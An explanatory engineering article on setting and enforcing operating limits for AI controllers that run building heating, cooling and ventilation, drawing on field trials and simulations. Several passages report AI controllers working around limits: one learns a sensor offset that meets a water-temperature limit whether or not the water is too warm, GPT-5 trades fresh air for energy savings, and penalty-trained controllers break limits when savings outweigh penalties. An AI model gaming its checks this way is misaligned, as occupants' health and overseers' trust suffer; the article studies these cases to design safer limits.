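# Operating limits for AI controllers in buildings

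## What an AI controller can change in a building

In most large buildings, a building management system (BMS), a network of computers and small controllers, runs the heating, cooling and ventilation. It follows fixed rules, called the building's conventional sequence, such as starting the fans at eight, cooling the supply air to a certain temperature, and starting a second chiller when the first cannot keep up. Some owners now add an AI controller on top of the BMS. An AI controller is software that chooses plant commands using machine learning, optimisation or a language model.

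AI controllers are attractive because they can save energy. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let a learning controller run the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building on alternate days for three months each. It used about 9% and 13% less energy than the conventional sequence. But the same software can also leave a room without enough fresh air or wear out a compressor while reducing energy use. To prevent this, operating limits restrict what the AI controller may command and specify the condition the plant and rooms must stay in. Together, these limits form the operating envelope. Which limits a building needs depends first on what its AI controller can change.

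### One command, from software to valve

*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) describes a physics simulation of a four-zone office in Tokyo, built to compare controllers. The simulated equipment is ordinary. A chiller (a large refrigeration machine) cools water, and a pump pushes the water through a coil inside the air handler. A fan in the air handler blows a mixture of outdoor air and returning room air across the coil. Ducts carry the cooled air to the four zones, where a damper (a motorised flap) sets each zone's share. The rooms should stay between 25 and 27°C, and carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm). Carbon dioxide serves as a gauge of fresh air because people exhale it.

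Suppose that on a hot afternoon the AI controller sets the target temperature for the air leaving the coil to 14°C instead of 16°C. It writes this target, called a setpoint, to the BMS, often over BACnet, a protocol that ranks competing commands by priority. The BMS passes the setpoint to the local controller, a small computer wired to the air handler. The local controller runs a control loop that compares the setpoint with a temperature sensor in the duct and moves the chilled-water valve according to the size of the gap and how long it has lasted. More cold water runs through the coil, the air cools, and as the sensor reading falls, the loop starts to close the valve. The BMS also sends the reading to the AI controller, which uses it for its next decision, five minutes later in the Tokyo office. The room temperatures that matter to occupants change later still.

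A commercial BMS mostly holds setpoints that people chose, as Barooah explains in *Building Energy Management System*, but the conventional sequence adjusts some of them. In the Tokyo office, its rules come largely from Guideline 36, a set of control sequences published by the American engineering society ASHRAE. Every two minutes, the sequence lowers the duct pressure setpoint by 12 pascals to save fan power. If any zone's damper is more than 95% open, a sign that the zone is short of air, the sequence instead raises the setpoint by 12 pascals for each such damper. The rules don't use forecasts. Over five simulated summer days, they kept temperatures in the band for 90% of occupied time, and carbon dioxide peaked at 1,083 ppm. So the conventional sequence, which takes over when an AI controller fails, also breaches limits.

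### Where the AI attaches

Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, sort learning controllers by which point in this chain they write to. When setting limits, that point matters more than the algorithm because it determines how much of the existing controls remains between the software and the plant.

The smallest change an AI controller can make is to tune a loop. It adjusts the gains, the numbers that set how strongly the valve reacts to an error, while the loop still issues the commands. Bad gains make the valve swing back and forth around the position it should hold. Technicians use this effect to tune by hand, raising the gain until the loop oscillates and then cutting it to about half. In a shared water circuit, one swinging valve changes the pressure at neighbouring valves, which move in response, and the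 circuit may never settle. The swinging shows up within a few cycles of the loop, and its main effects are unsteady temperatures and worn valves. The review's main example of learned tuning is a chemical reactor, though, so that example is weak evidence of how well this works in buildings.

An AI controller that chooses setpoints has more influence over the building. The one that Luo and colleagues tested at one site set twelve quantities, including the water temperature of each chiller (from 40 to 52°F, about 4 to 11°C), the flow of water to the cooling towers, and the number of pumps and chillers running. The local loops and the safety checks in the BMS stayed in place, but a loop that works well will hold a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one. Chilled water at 11°C on a humid afternoon may leave the rooms warm and clammy even though every loop is on target and no alarm sounds. How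 quickly a bad choice does damage depends on the setpoint. A new water flow takes effect within about five minutes, whereas the choice of how many chillers to run commits the plant for hours. That last choice is really a direct command to equipment, though it is often made along with the setpoints. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list learning combined with predictive control as a separate class, but its output is also a target for the loops to follow.

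An AI controller that drives equipment directly removes the local feedback loop. In the Tokyo office, the learned controllers set the positions of four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper and the chilled-water valve, and the speed of the fan. Each command stood for five minutes, with no loop to correct it if the air came out too cold. Errors can take effect long before the next decision. For example, a fan at full speed against nearly closed dampers raises the duct pressure in seconds. Shioda and colleagues kept one fixed rule beneath the learned controllers. While the air handler runs, the simulation raises any zone-damper command below 40% open to 40%. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues likewise observe that learning rarely replaces the lower control layer completely.

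### Three kinds of AI controller

Model predictive control carries a mathematical model of the building and plans ahead. At each step it solves an optimisation problem, which in Barooah's formulation comes to this:

minimise J(u, x, d) subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ), x ∈ X, u ∈ U

Here u is the series of commands, x is the resulting temperatures and other conditions, d is the forecast of weather and occupants, J is the energy use, and f is the model. X and U are the sets of permitted conditions and permitted commands. The controller usually applies the first command of the plan, then solves the whole problem again with new measurements. This kind of controller can include limits directly, through X and U, but their reliability depends on the accuracy of f and d, and occupancy is especially hard to forecast.

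Reinforcement learning software tries commands, in a simulator or on the real plant, and shifts towards those that receive a higher numerical reward. The controller in the Luo trial used ten neural networks to score up to 100,000 candidate commands every five minutes, after discarding the forbidden ones. Its experiments and daily retraining both matter for limits. About one decision in twenty deliberately tested a promising command about which the networks disagreed, and because of the retraining, the controller that an engineer examined on Monday had changed somewhat by Friday. Some designs put the limits into the reward itself. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a learning controller chooses chiller flows and, through them, which chillers run, and only a soft penalty discourages frequent switching. With a penalty of that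 sort, a trained controller will exceed the limit whenever the saving is larger than the penalty.

A language-model agent receives sensor readings as text and writes commands as text, which ordinary code then parses. Its main appeal is that it needs no training on the particular building. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) contrasts a system in which language models write and debug a conventional predictive controller with one in which the model itself sets the schedule for household appliances. An engineer can test the finished controller code before it runs, whereas a model that schedules appliances directly makes a new decision each time. The reasoning that accompanies a decision may not be reassuring either. When Shioda and colleagues ran a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, one log included this reasoning about whether a nearly closed outdoor-air damper would leave a zone short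 of air: "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay."

### What can go wrong

Most of the harms are familiar to any building engineer, and people cause them too.

| Harm | How a command can cause it | Rough time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen coil | Opening the outdoor-air damper in freezing weather with too little warm water in the coil; the water freezes and splits the tubes | Minutes |
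| Overheated servers | Cutting cooling or airflow to a server room | Minutes |
| Poor ventilation | Closing the outdoor-air damper on occupied rooms | Tens of minutes |
| Unsafe hot water | Holding a tank lukewarm, so that *Legionella* bacteria grow, or sending water to taps hot enough to scald | Days for bacteria, seconds for a scald |
| Worn equipment | Starting and stopping chillers, or moving valves, too often | Weeks to years |
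| Discomfort | Leaving rooms too hot, too cold or too humid | Under an hour to several hours |

Changes that can cause harm quickly call for protective devices that act without waiting for any software. Ventilation deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Outdoor air on a hot day takes energy to cool and dry, so an energy-saving objective favors bringing in less of it, and occupants notice stale air much less readily than heat. Wear is also easy to miss because it builds up over many chiller starts, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

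### Limits on commands and limits on conditions

Almost everything in that table is a condition of the plant or the room, which the AI controller changes only indirectly, by commanding valves, speeds and setpoints. Most of the engineering therefore depends on the distinction between action limits and state limits. An action limit applies to the command itself, such as "chiller setpoint no higher than 52°F", and fixed code can check it before the command goes out. A state limit applies to what happens afterwards, such as "supply water never warmer than 45°F over the next 15 minutes", and checking it in advance requires a forecast. In the formula above, U represents the action limits and X the state limits.

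Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 action limits and 24 state limits at their plant. They could guarantee the action limits because the software never proposed a command outside them. For the state limits, they could promise only that the controller would avoid commands its model predicted would cause a breach. In operation, the controller met the state limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional sequence did.

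In the Tokyo office, controllers that kept to the same action limits still produced quite different air quality. Code clipped every command to its permitted range, so no controller could break an action limit. GPT-5, driving the equipment directly in three runs, used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than the conventional sequence. But carbon dioxide exceeded 1,000 ppm for 5 to 7% of occupied time, compared with under 3% for the conventional sequence. In the run that the paper reports in detail, GPT-5 also drew about 8% less outdoor air. The excesses were small, and the peak in that run, 1,033 ppm, was lower than the conventional sequence's. A reinforcement-learning controller under the same action limits used 4.5% less electricity, with more outdoor air and almost no time above 1,000 ppm.

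Nothing enforces the limits written into GPT-5's instructions. In early runs, the prompt gave only a 1,000 ppm target, and the model tended to hold the rooms near 900 ppm. Shioda and colleagues then added an upper limit of 1,050 ppm. They suggest that the settings may partly explain the breaches, though they did not isolate the effect.

In the Luo trial, one action limit protected the chillers by forbidding the controller to switch any of them on or off more than once every two hours. A log of past commands is enough to check compliance. But a chiller stopped at noon has to stay off until two, so before stopping it, the controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can carry the load for those two hours. The limit therefore makes a breach of the room limits more likely. The engineers eventually used fixed rules instead of the learned model to decide how many chillers to run.

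The state limit on supply water was 45°F, measured in the common pipe, but the sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor. The AI controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction, which it was if the pipe sensor was right. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm even though the pipe reading still met the state limit. An action limit of 45°F on the chiller setpoint would have blocked the move in either case, but it would have wasted some energy if the pipe sensor was right.

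### How far language models have come

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four studies reached a pilot in a real building, and two of those describe the same office trial. None of the 66 reported sustained operation. The reviewers rated three studies as near-term for industry adoption, 63 as research only and none as ready now. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. The exception that people cite is the office trial, in which a language model chose settings for an occupied office over about seven and a half weeks, with feedback from the occupants. The study reported energy savings of 47.9%. No study gave a language model unsupervised control of equipment where a mistake would endanger people or machinery.

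These ratings reflect the available evidence more than the models' ability. A "ready now" rating required sustained or repeated use in routine operation, so a capable model doesn't qualify if nobody has run it for long enough. The review covers papers only up to March 2026 and leaves out preprints, so it may miss the newest systems and the failed ones. A single reviewer did all the coding. The studies mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The Tokyo experiment came out in July 2026, too late for the review, and even it used a GPT-5 version from August 2025. This evidence doesn't show how well current models would do in a real plant.

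In October 2026, Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, whose AI agents are meant to "autonomously coordinate actions" across a site's existing systems. A pilot is under way at Nvidia's Voyager campus (Climate Control News, *AI platform for facility operations*, 2026). Honeywell's chief technology officer says that humans will run it for now (Lichtenberg, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, 2026).

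## Writing the operating envelope

Before an AI controller is installed, most of a building's limits exist only in BMS code, equipment manuals and the memory of the people who run the plant. Writing an operating envelope largely means turning what people know into inequalities, then finding out which are wrong. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could tell at once whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance in a form that software could check, and their first list contradicted itself in places.

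### From a harm to a number

Starting from the harms is better than starting from the points that the AI controller can write to. Someone who sets a sensible range for each point in turn may well miss a harm that depends on two of them, such as a chiller running while too few pumps push water through it.

Each harm then needs a variable that shows it early enough to act on. For a freezing coil, the air temperature beside the coil is much better than room temperature, since the rooms can stay warm until the tubes split. For stale air, outdoor airflow makes a better limit than carbon dioxide, because it changes as soon as the damper moves and ventilation codes regulate it directly. Carbon dioxide is useful as a check, but it builds up only after people have been in a room for a while, and the reading can be low in a nearly empty room with hardly any outdoor air coming in.

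When a code covers a harm, the operating limit should come from that code. *MPC for Energy Efficient HVAC Control with Humidity and Latent Heat Considerations* (2019) lists three requirements for a zone's minimum airflow. The flow has to meet ASHRAE Standard 62.1, the American ventilation standard, and keep the building at a slightly higher pressure than the outdoors. It also has to carry enough heat in the coldest design weather without the supply air going much above 30°C, because hotter air tends to collect under the ceiling. The limit is the largest flow that any of these requires. The ventilation requirement depends on the room's use, size and number of occupants, so an engineer has to calculate it for each building.

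Copying a hot water temperature limit from the wrong document can be dangerous. An addendum to Guideline 36 (ASHRAE, 2024) lets the heating water in a plant with condensing boilers fall to 32.2°C. That is fine for water that circulates through heating coils, but *Legionella* would grow well in a tank at that temperature that feeds taps. The minimum temperature for tap water has to come from local health guidance, and the maximum from local rules on scalding. It is often simpler not to give the AI controller write access to the tap water controls.

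The freeze limit needs similar care, because cold outdoor air can cross a coil in a stream and may freeze one corner while the average reading is still several degrees above 0°C. The setting should come from the local mechanical code and the coil's manufacturer. The written envelope should name the source document, edition and clause beside each of these limits, so that someone can check the figure when the code changes.

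Other figures come from equipment data or contracts. The same addendum raises the heating-water minimum to 68.3°C for non-condensing boilers, because cooler water can make their exhaust gases condense and corrode the metal. In the data centre modelled in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), the service agreement requires air entering the servers to stay between 18 and 27°C, at 30 to 60% relative humidity. Some limits come only from operators' experience of what happens without them. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues had a threshold for the aisles where servers draw in cold air, and added another for the air leaving each cooling unit after consulting the site's engineers.

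The next step is the margin. Suppose the servers' limit is 27°C. The sensor may be wrong by 0.5°C, the air can warm by 0.2°C a minute when cooling drops, and a correction takes five minutes to arrive and take effect. Then the limit to give the AI controller is

27 − 0.5 − (0.2 × 5) = 25.5°C

A temperature limit also depends on where the sensor sits. The controller in *MPC-Based Hierarchical Control of a Multi-Zone Commercial HVAC System* (2021) regulates air before it passes a fan, which warms it by 1.11°C. To deliver air at about 12.8°C, the baseline therefore holds it at 11.67°C at the coil. This offset corrects for a known effect, and the margin for unknown error is added to it. Margins increase energy use, and they accumulate when the manufacturer, the designer and the operator each add one without telling the others. Recording the raw figure and the margin separately makes it possible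 to remove the excess later.

Finally, each limit needs a named person who may change it, and that person should have to answer for any resulting harm. The AI controller's supplier can propose changes but shouldn't be able to make them alone, because each relaxed limit makes its savings look better.

### The forms a limit can take

The simplest limit is a range. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model sets heating and cooling setpoints for five simulated zones. Code accepts heating setpoints from 12 to 23.25°C and cooling setpoints from 23.25 to 30°C. Both ranges include 23.25°C, so the code also checks that the heating setpoint is strictly below the cooling one. Rules that relate two commands are easy to forget when each command has its own row in a spreadsheet. Ranges can also be too wide to protect much. One of the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled allowed 700 to 5,400 gallons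 per minute (gpm) of condenser water, the water that carries heat to the cooling towers, and tower setpoints from 40 to 100°F (about 4 to 38°C). A command well inside those ranges could still be bad, depending on which machines were running.

A range also doesn't stop a setpoint from jumping from one end to the other. A step limit caps the change in one command, and a rate limit caps the change in a given time. The two are equivalent if commands arrive on a fixed schedule. But if a software fault sends six commands in a minute, only the rate limit keeps the steps from adding up to a large change.

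Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learning controller for chilled-water valves in hotels, with a limit of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. The code works out each valve position like this, then clips the result to between 0 and 100%:

new position = last position + clip(requested − last position, −10, +10)

"Last position" here means the last command that the valve carried out, whoever issued it. Suppose the AI controller set the valve to 40% and a technician then moved it to 80%. If the AI controller now asks for 30%, the valve goes to 70%. If the code had counted from the AI controller's own last command of 40%, it would have let the valve fall 50 points at once, from 80% to 30%. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that, in a field test in a home, the actions the controllers chose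 sometimes differed from those the equipment carried out.

Rate limits slow the response to an overheating room, though. At 10 points per cycle, a closed valve needs 50 minutes to open fully. Ali and colleagues have so far run the controller only in shadow mode, logging its commands for 104 units without sending them, so nobody knows yet how much this delay matters in the hotel.

A limit on cumulative change keeps small steps from adding up to a large change. A setpoint that may move 0.5°C every five minutes can move 6°C in an hour. A cumulative limit might require the highest and lowest setpoints of the past hour to be no more than 2°C apart.

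Minimum on and off times, such as the Luo trial's two-hour rule for chillers, protect motors and compressors. The plant in that trial also had to share running time among its chillers over several weeks, and the order in which they started could change only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues did not let the AI controller set that order, because a decision with effects weeks away was so different from its other decisions. For valves, Ali and colleagues use a shorter hold of three cycles and ignore changes smaller than 2%.

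Some limits have to move with the weather or the operating mode. Luo and colleagues give this example, in which t₁ is a measured temperature and the other letters are a mixture of measurements and managers' settings:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

The formula has the shape of an ordinary outdoor reset, in which the permitted water temperature falls as the weather gets hotter. Suppose the managers want water at 50°F when it is 60°F outside (l₁ and l₂) and at 42°F when it is 90°F outside (h₁ and h₂). At an outdoor temperature (o₁) of 75°F, the straight line between those points gives 46°F. The formula adds 3°F of tolerance, for a limit of 49°F. The inner "min" and "max" stop the line at its two endpoints, and h₃ is an absolute ceiling, such as 50°F, that applies in any weather.

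A state limit needs a time horizon as well as a number. The limit usually applies to the highest or lowest reading within that time, but it can also apply to a total, such as no more than 30 minutes a day above 26°C in any room. A total suits discomfort better because a brief excess does little harm. The horizon should be at least as long as the command takes to have its effect. Otherwise, a command that will overheat a room in 20 minutes could pass a 15-minute check.

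The operating envelope should also cover cases where no command can satisfy a state limit. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for data-centre scheduling, separates hard limits, which its predictive controller must satisfy, from soft ones, which it may exceed with a penalty. For a room, the soft limit could be T ≤ 26 + s, where s is the excess in degrees and the controller adds a penalty for s to its energy cost. If a chiller fails on a hot day, a hard limit of 26°C leaves the controller with no solution, while the soft limit lets it find the least bad one. Somebody has to choose the penalty, though, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific values from people, perhaps because few managers know how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth.

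### Bounded resets in Guideline 36

Control engineers were combining several of these forms long before learning controllers came along. The rule that lowered and raised duct pressure in the Tokyo office is an example of what Guideline 36 calls trim and respond. The trim is the small, regular step in the energy-saving direction, and the response is the step back when enough zones send requests for more air or cooling. The 2024 addendum suggests these starting values:

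| Setpoint | Range | Trim | Response per request | Largest response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duct pressure | 25 Pa to the design maximum | −12 Pa | +15 Pa | +32 Pa | 2 min |
| Upper limit for cooled supply air | The system's minimum to its maximum | +0.1°C | −0.2°C | −0.6°C | 2 min |
| Chilled water, where coils have their own pumps | The plant's minimum to 15.6°C | +0.4°C | −0.6°C | −1.4°C | 5 min |
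| Heating water | 32.2 or 68.3°C, depending on the boiler, to the design maximum | −1.1°C | +1.7°C | +3.9°C | 5 min |

An earlier addendum, ASHRAE (2019), works through an example with slightly different numbers: a trim of 10 Pa, a response of 15 Pa per request, a cap of 37 Pa, and the first two requests ignored. The duct pressure setpoint starts at 120 Pa. With one request at 12:02 and two at 12:04, it falls to 110 and then 100 Pa. At 12:06 there are three requests, one more than the number ignored, so it rises to 115 Pa. Four requests then raise it to 145 Pa. At 12:10 six zones send requests. Four of those requests count, which would raise the setpoint by 60 Pa, but the cap limits the increase to 37 Pa, so it reaches 182 Pa.

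The caps are deliberately uneven. With the 2024 values, duct pressure can fall by at most 6 Pa a minute but rise by up to 16, so the system saves energy slowly and corrects itself quickly. Rate limits on AI controllers should usually be uneven in the same way. The supply-air row also contains a weather limit. Requests change only the upper limit, and the setpoint moves from that limit in cool weather to the system's coldest setting in hot weather.

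Even this simple logic needed correcting. Before the 2019 addendum, the BMS trimmed the setpoint at every interval, even when it also responded to requests. If the two adjustments were equal, they cancelled out and the setpoint stuck. The BMS now does one or the other at each interval. The 2024 addendum corrected the default number of ignored requests, which had been two regardless of system size. Designers seldom changed this placeholder, though it could waste energy in a large system. The default is now 10% of the zones or systems that can send requests, and zero where a zone is critical.

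The same logic can work outside offices. *LC-Opt* (2025) adapts it to the liquid that cools servers, with a range of 18 to 30°C, a trim of 0.1°C and a response of 0.3°C per request.

These ranges are a good starting point for an AI controller, but they depend on the requests. A minimum duct pressure of 25 Pa is acceptable in Guideline 36 because requests from zones that are short of air will raise the setpoint again. An AI controller with the same range that isn't required to respond to requests could hold 25 Pa all afternoon while the far end of the duct gets almost no air. Either requests must still be able to raise the setpoint, or the range has to be narrower. The Guideline 36 sequence that Shioda and colleagues adapted for Tokyo used 250 to 600 Pa.

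### The 2022 trial and its limits

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, give an unusually frank account of applying a long list of limits to real plants. They ran their tests at a university plant serving several buildings and at a mixed-use site with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI controller and Trane's conventional sequence ran on alternate days, so the researchers excluded the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's lingering effects out of the other's results. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

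In some five-minute cycles, the 59 action limits and 24 state limits together left the AI controller with no permitted command. Each limit looked reasonable on its own, but the managers had picked some of the values, and certain combinations were incompatible. When that happened, control went back to the conventional sequence while the researchers worked out which limits conflicted and asked Trane and the managers which ones the plant needed.

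Limits that were merely too tight were harder to notice, because the AI controller kept operating within them. The researchers found several by comparing its decisions with those of the conventional sequence, which sometimes took actions that the AI controller would have taken if the limits had allowed it. Some state limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers worked with Trane to relax these limits.

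However, not every limit that the old sequence breaks should be relaxed. The old sequence in the Tokyo office, for example, broke the carbon dioxide limit, and there the sequence should be fixed rather than the limit raised. Replaying a year of BMS records against a draft envelope takes little work and will find most of these cases. Someone who knows the plant then has to decide whether the limit or the old behaviour is wrong.

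The replay will also catch simple errors. Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the limits set on them. If a ceiling of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports chilled water temperature in Celsius, the limit will never take effect, and no alarm will reveal the mistake.

The savings of 9% and 13% are credible for those plants in those months, but it is unclear how far they generalise. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI controller did best in cool weather with light loads, so it might save less over a full summer. On the other hand, Trane's sequence had just been tuned, and an average plant would have been easier to beat. Alternating the controllers by day may also have distorted the results. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement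 learning*, suspect that heat stored in a building's structure can affect comparisons for several days after a change of controller. Dropping two hours would not remove that effect. It was probably small here, because the AI controller ran the cooling plant and did not choose the room temperatures, but nobody measured it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trial as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

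### What later field work adds

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on field tests of predictive control and reinforcement learning. They judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings, such as comparing a real building with a simulated one. Among the more reliable tests in commercial buildings, energy savings averaged 15%, weighted by test length, so the Luo results look ordinary. The review also found that most reinforcement-learning papers turned their comfort and equipment limits into penalties in the reward, because the common algorithms don't handle limits easily.

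Penalties can keep a controller within its limits. Zhan and colleagues ran a controller that used them for 2,000 hours in a working data centre, where it cut cooling energy by 14 to 21% and broke no safety or operating limit. Its penalty for each temperature sensor was proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the sensor's reading and ρ is the threshold. This expression equals 0.13 two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 two degrees above it. The penalty therefore starts to grow before the temperature reaches the threshold, which gives the controller some margin. But 2,000 hours is only about 12 weeks, and a rare combination of heat and equipment failure could still make exceeding the threshold worth the penalty.

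The chiller controller in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* went below the chillers' minimum load more often than the rule-based controller did. The excursions were short and happened when the campus needed very little cooling. But those are the hours a minimum-load limit is meant for, so good average compliance is not very reassuring.

A learning controller can also keep a building more comfortable than the conventional sequence does. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a two-month trial by Silvestri and others in a real building, in which a learned controller kept temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

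*Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these projects, in which a predictive controller ran two floors of a California office for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. The limits on supply-air temperature and minimum outdoor airflow were hard, while those on room temperature were soft. During occupied hours, each rooftop unit had to deliver at least 25% of its fan's nominal airflow to meet the ventilation requirement.

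Before the tests in spring 2025, compressors failed in two of the four rooftop units. At first the predictive controller still planned as if it had full cooling, and it sent 100% commands to compressors that were not running. The researchers then lowered the controller's maximum cooling power to zero for one unit and 50% for the other, without changing the algorithm. That night the controller blew cold outdoor air through the building until morning. This overcooled some rooms, but the next warm day was more comfortable.

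During an earlier test, operators closed the outdoor-air dampers completely because of wildfire smoke, and the predictive controller malfunctioned because its calculations still treated outdoor air as available. Zanetti and colleagues wrote a wildfire mode that sets both the minimum and the maximum outdoor airflow to zero. If they had set only the maximum to zero, the minimum would have exceeded it and no command would have been permitted. Because this mode suspends the ventilation limit that protects the occupants, a written envelope should state who may switch the mode on and when it expires.

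Soft limits also need someone responsible for them. In the summer 2025 test, the controller ran mostly unattended, with slightly less weight on room temperature than before. Energy use fell, partly because of the lower weight, and no occupant complained. But the change also slightly loosened every temperature limit in the building, even though their numerical values stayed the same.

### A worked example

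This example uses an invented office building with one chiller, two chilled-water pumps and one large air handler. The AI controller chooses the chilled-water setpoint, the outdoor airflow, and which machines run. It cannot write to the hot-water system for the taps. The figures below are illustrative, not recommendations.

| Harm | Limit | Basis and margin | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
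| Warm, humid rooms | Chilled-water setpoint between 5 and 10°C | Chiller data for the lower end, operators' experience for the upper | Facilities manager |
| Unsteady valves | Setpoint moves at most 0.5°C in 5 minutes and 2°C in an hour | Trial on site | Controls engineer |
| Ice in the chiller | At least 1,500 gpm of water (about 95 litres a second) while the chiller runs | Chiller data | Chief engineer, with the manufacturer's written consent |
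| Compressor wear | Chiller runs for at least 60 minutes and stays off for at least 30 | Chiller data | Chief engineer |
| Overheated pump motor | Pump stays off for 30 minutes after stopping | Motor data | Chief engineer |
| Stale air | At least 3,300 litres of outdoor air a second while people are in | Ventilation code calculation of 3,000, plus 10% for sensor error | Ventilation engineer |
| Frozen coil | At most 3,600 litres of outdoor air a second when it is below 5°C outside | Coil data of 4,000, less 10% for sensor error | Chief engineer |
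| Hot rooms | No occupied room forecast above 26°C in the next hour | Lease limit of 26.5°C, less 0.5°C for sensor error | Facilities manager |

On a cold day, the two airflow limits are only 300 litres a second apart. If a cautious engineer tightened each limit by another 10%, the minimum would rise to 3,630 and the maximum would fall to 3,240, leaving no airflow that satisfies both. For quantities like this, engineers can easily check for a conflict by comparing the highest minimum with the lowest maximum in every mode.

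Conflicts between machines are harder to see. Suppose that the chiller starts at 13:45 and needs both pumps, since one pump alone delivers 1,200 gpm. At 14:00, pump B trips on an electrical fault that clears by itself. Pump A is still running. The AI controller has these choices:

| Chiller | Pump B | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on | Stays off | Water flow: 1,200 gpm instead of 1,500 |
| Stays on | Restarts | Pump's 30 minutes off |
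| Stops | Stays off | Chiller's 60-minute run |
| Stops | Restarts | Pump's 30 minutes off and chiller's 60-minute run |

Stopping pump A as well would not help, so every option breaks something.

An engineer can find this problem on paper months earlier. Each of the three machines is either running or stopped, and either free to change or held by a timer, which gives four conditions per machine and 64 combinations. A short program tries all eight on/off commands in each combination and reports the combinations where none is legal. Here it reports seven, and in all of them one timer holds the chiller on while another holds at least one pump off. The AI controller can't reach any of the seven through its own legal commands, because it may not stop a pump that the running chiller needs. They occur only after an equipment trip or a technician's intervention, so months of trouble-free operation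 would not reveal the problem.

Before ranking the limits, the engineer should check that they reflect what the equipment can tolerate. Someone may have copied the 1,500 gpm minimum from the design drawings, and chillers often tolerate less than their design flow. The engineer should ask the manufacturer rather than test the chiller at 1,200 gpm. If the manufacturer confirms that 1,100 gpm is safe, the limits no longer conflict.

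If 1,500 gpm is a true minimum, one of the timers needs an exception. Low flow can freeze the water inside the chiller within minutes, and restarting a hot motor may burn it out, but one early stop adds only a little wear to the compressor. The chief engineer therefore adds an exception to the envelope. When the flow drops below 1,500 gpm, the chiller stops regardless of its minimum run time, and the operator receives an alarm. With this exception, the program finds that every combination has a legal command.

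The effect on room temperature still needs checking. The chiller stops at 14:00, and its 30-minute off period and the pump's both end at 14:30. If the warmest room is at 24.5°C and gains 2°C an hour without cooling, it reaches 25.5°C by then, which is within the limit. On a hotter day, the room might exceed the limit. That limit would then have to be relaxed as well, and the operator would have half an hour to open windows, move people or find another source of cooling.

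## Enforcing fixed limits on every command

A written envelope restricts a controller only if software checks each command against it. For action limits, ordinary code can do this using the current settings and a record of recent changes. It is harder to decide where to put this code and what it should do with a command that breaks a limit.

### Where to put the limit

A limit can sit in the AI controller's own code, in a separate command checker between the AI controller and the BMS, in the BMS, or in the device that receives the command.

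Putting the limit in the AI's own code, as Luo and colleagues did, takes little work and lets the AI account for the limit when it plans. But a bug or an update in the AI software can also disable the limit. The limit may also apply to the wrong quantity. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran two controllers for a month each on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers kept the heat pump's planned power between a minimum and a maximum. But the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints, so the software sent the temperature it had planned for the next hour, and the heat pump sometimes drew a very different amount of power than planned.

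A fixed layer of code outside both controllers blocked any setpoint below 17°C, whichever controller was running, and the thermostat's firmware had its own bounds beneath that. Mulayim and colleagues write that the 17°C floor kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures. This slightly overstates its effect, because a floor on the setpoint can't keep the house warm if the heat pump breaks down or can't keep up in a cold spell. The floor didn't guarantee comfort either. In cold weather the learning controller generally held the house 1 to 2°C below the occupants' chosen temperatures, and they reported discomfort three times in the month. On two of those occasions the setpoint and the house were both at 18°C, 1°C above the floor.

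A separate checker of this kind keeps working when someone retrains or replaces the AI controller. It fails if the AI controller, or anything else, can reach the BMS by another route.

Limits in the BMS apply to people as well as software. The clearest example comes from outside buildings. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write recipes for a machine that deposits layers of ruthenium and carbon a few nanometres thick. The machine offers an agent 17 tools. Twelve only read information, four check, upload, start and stop recipes, and one commands devices directly. An access key determines which tools an agent can use, and this agent's key excluded the direct-command tool. The program that connects the agent to the machine forwards calls without imposing any limits. The machine's control application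 checks each call against the key, then applies the same interlocks that apply to the operators' panels.

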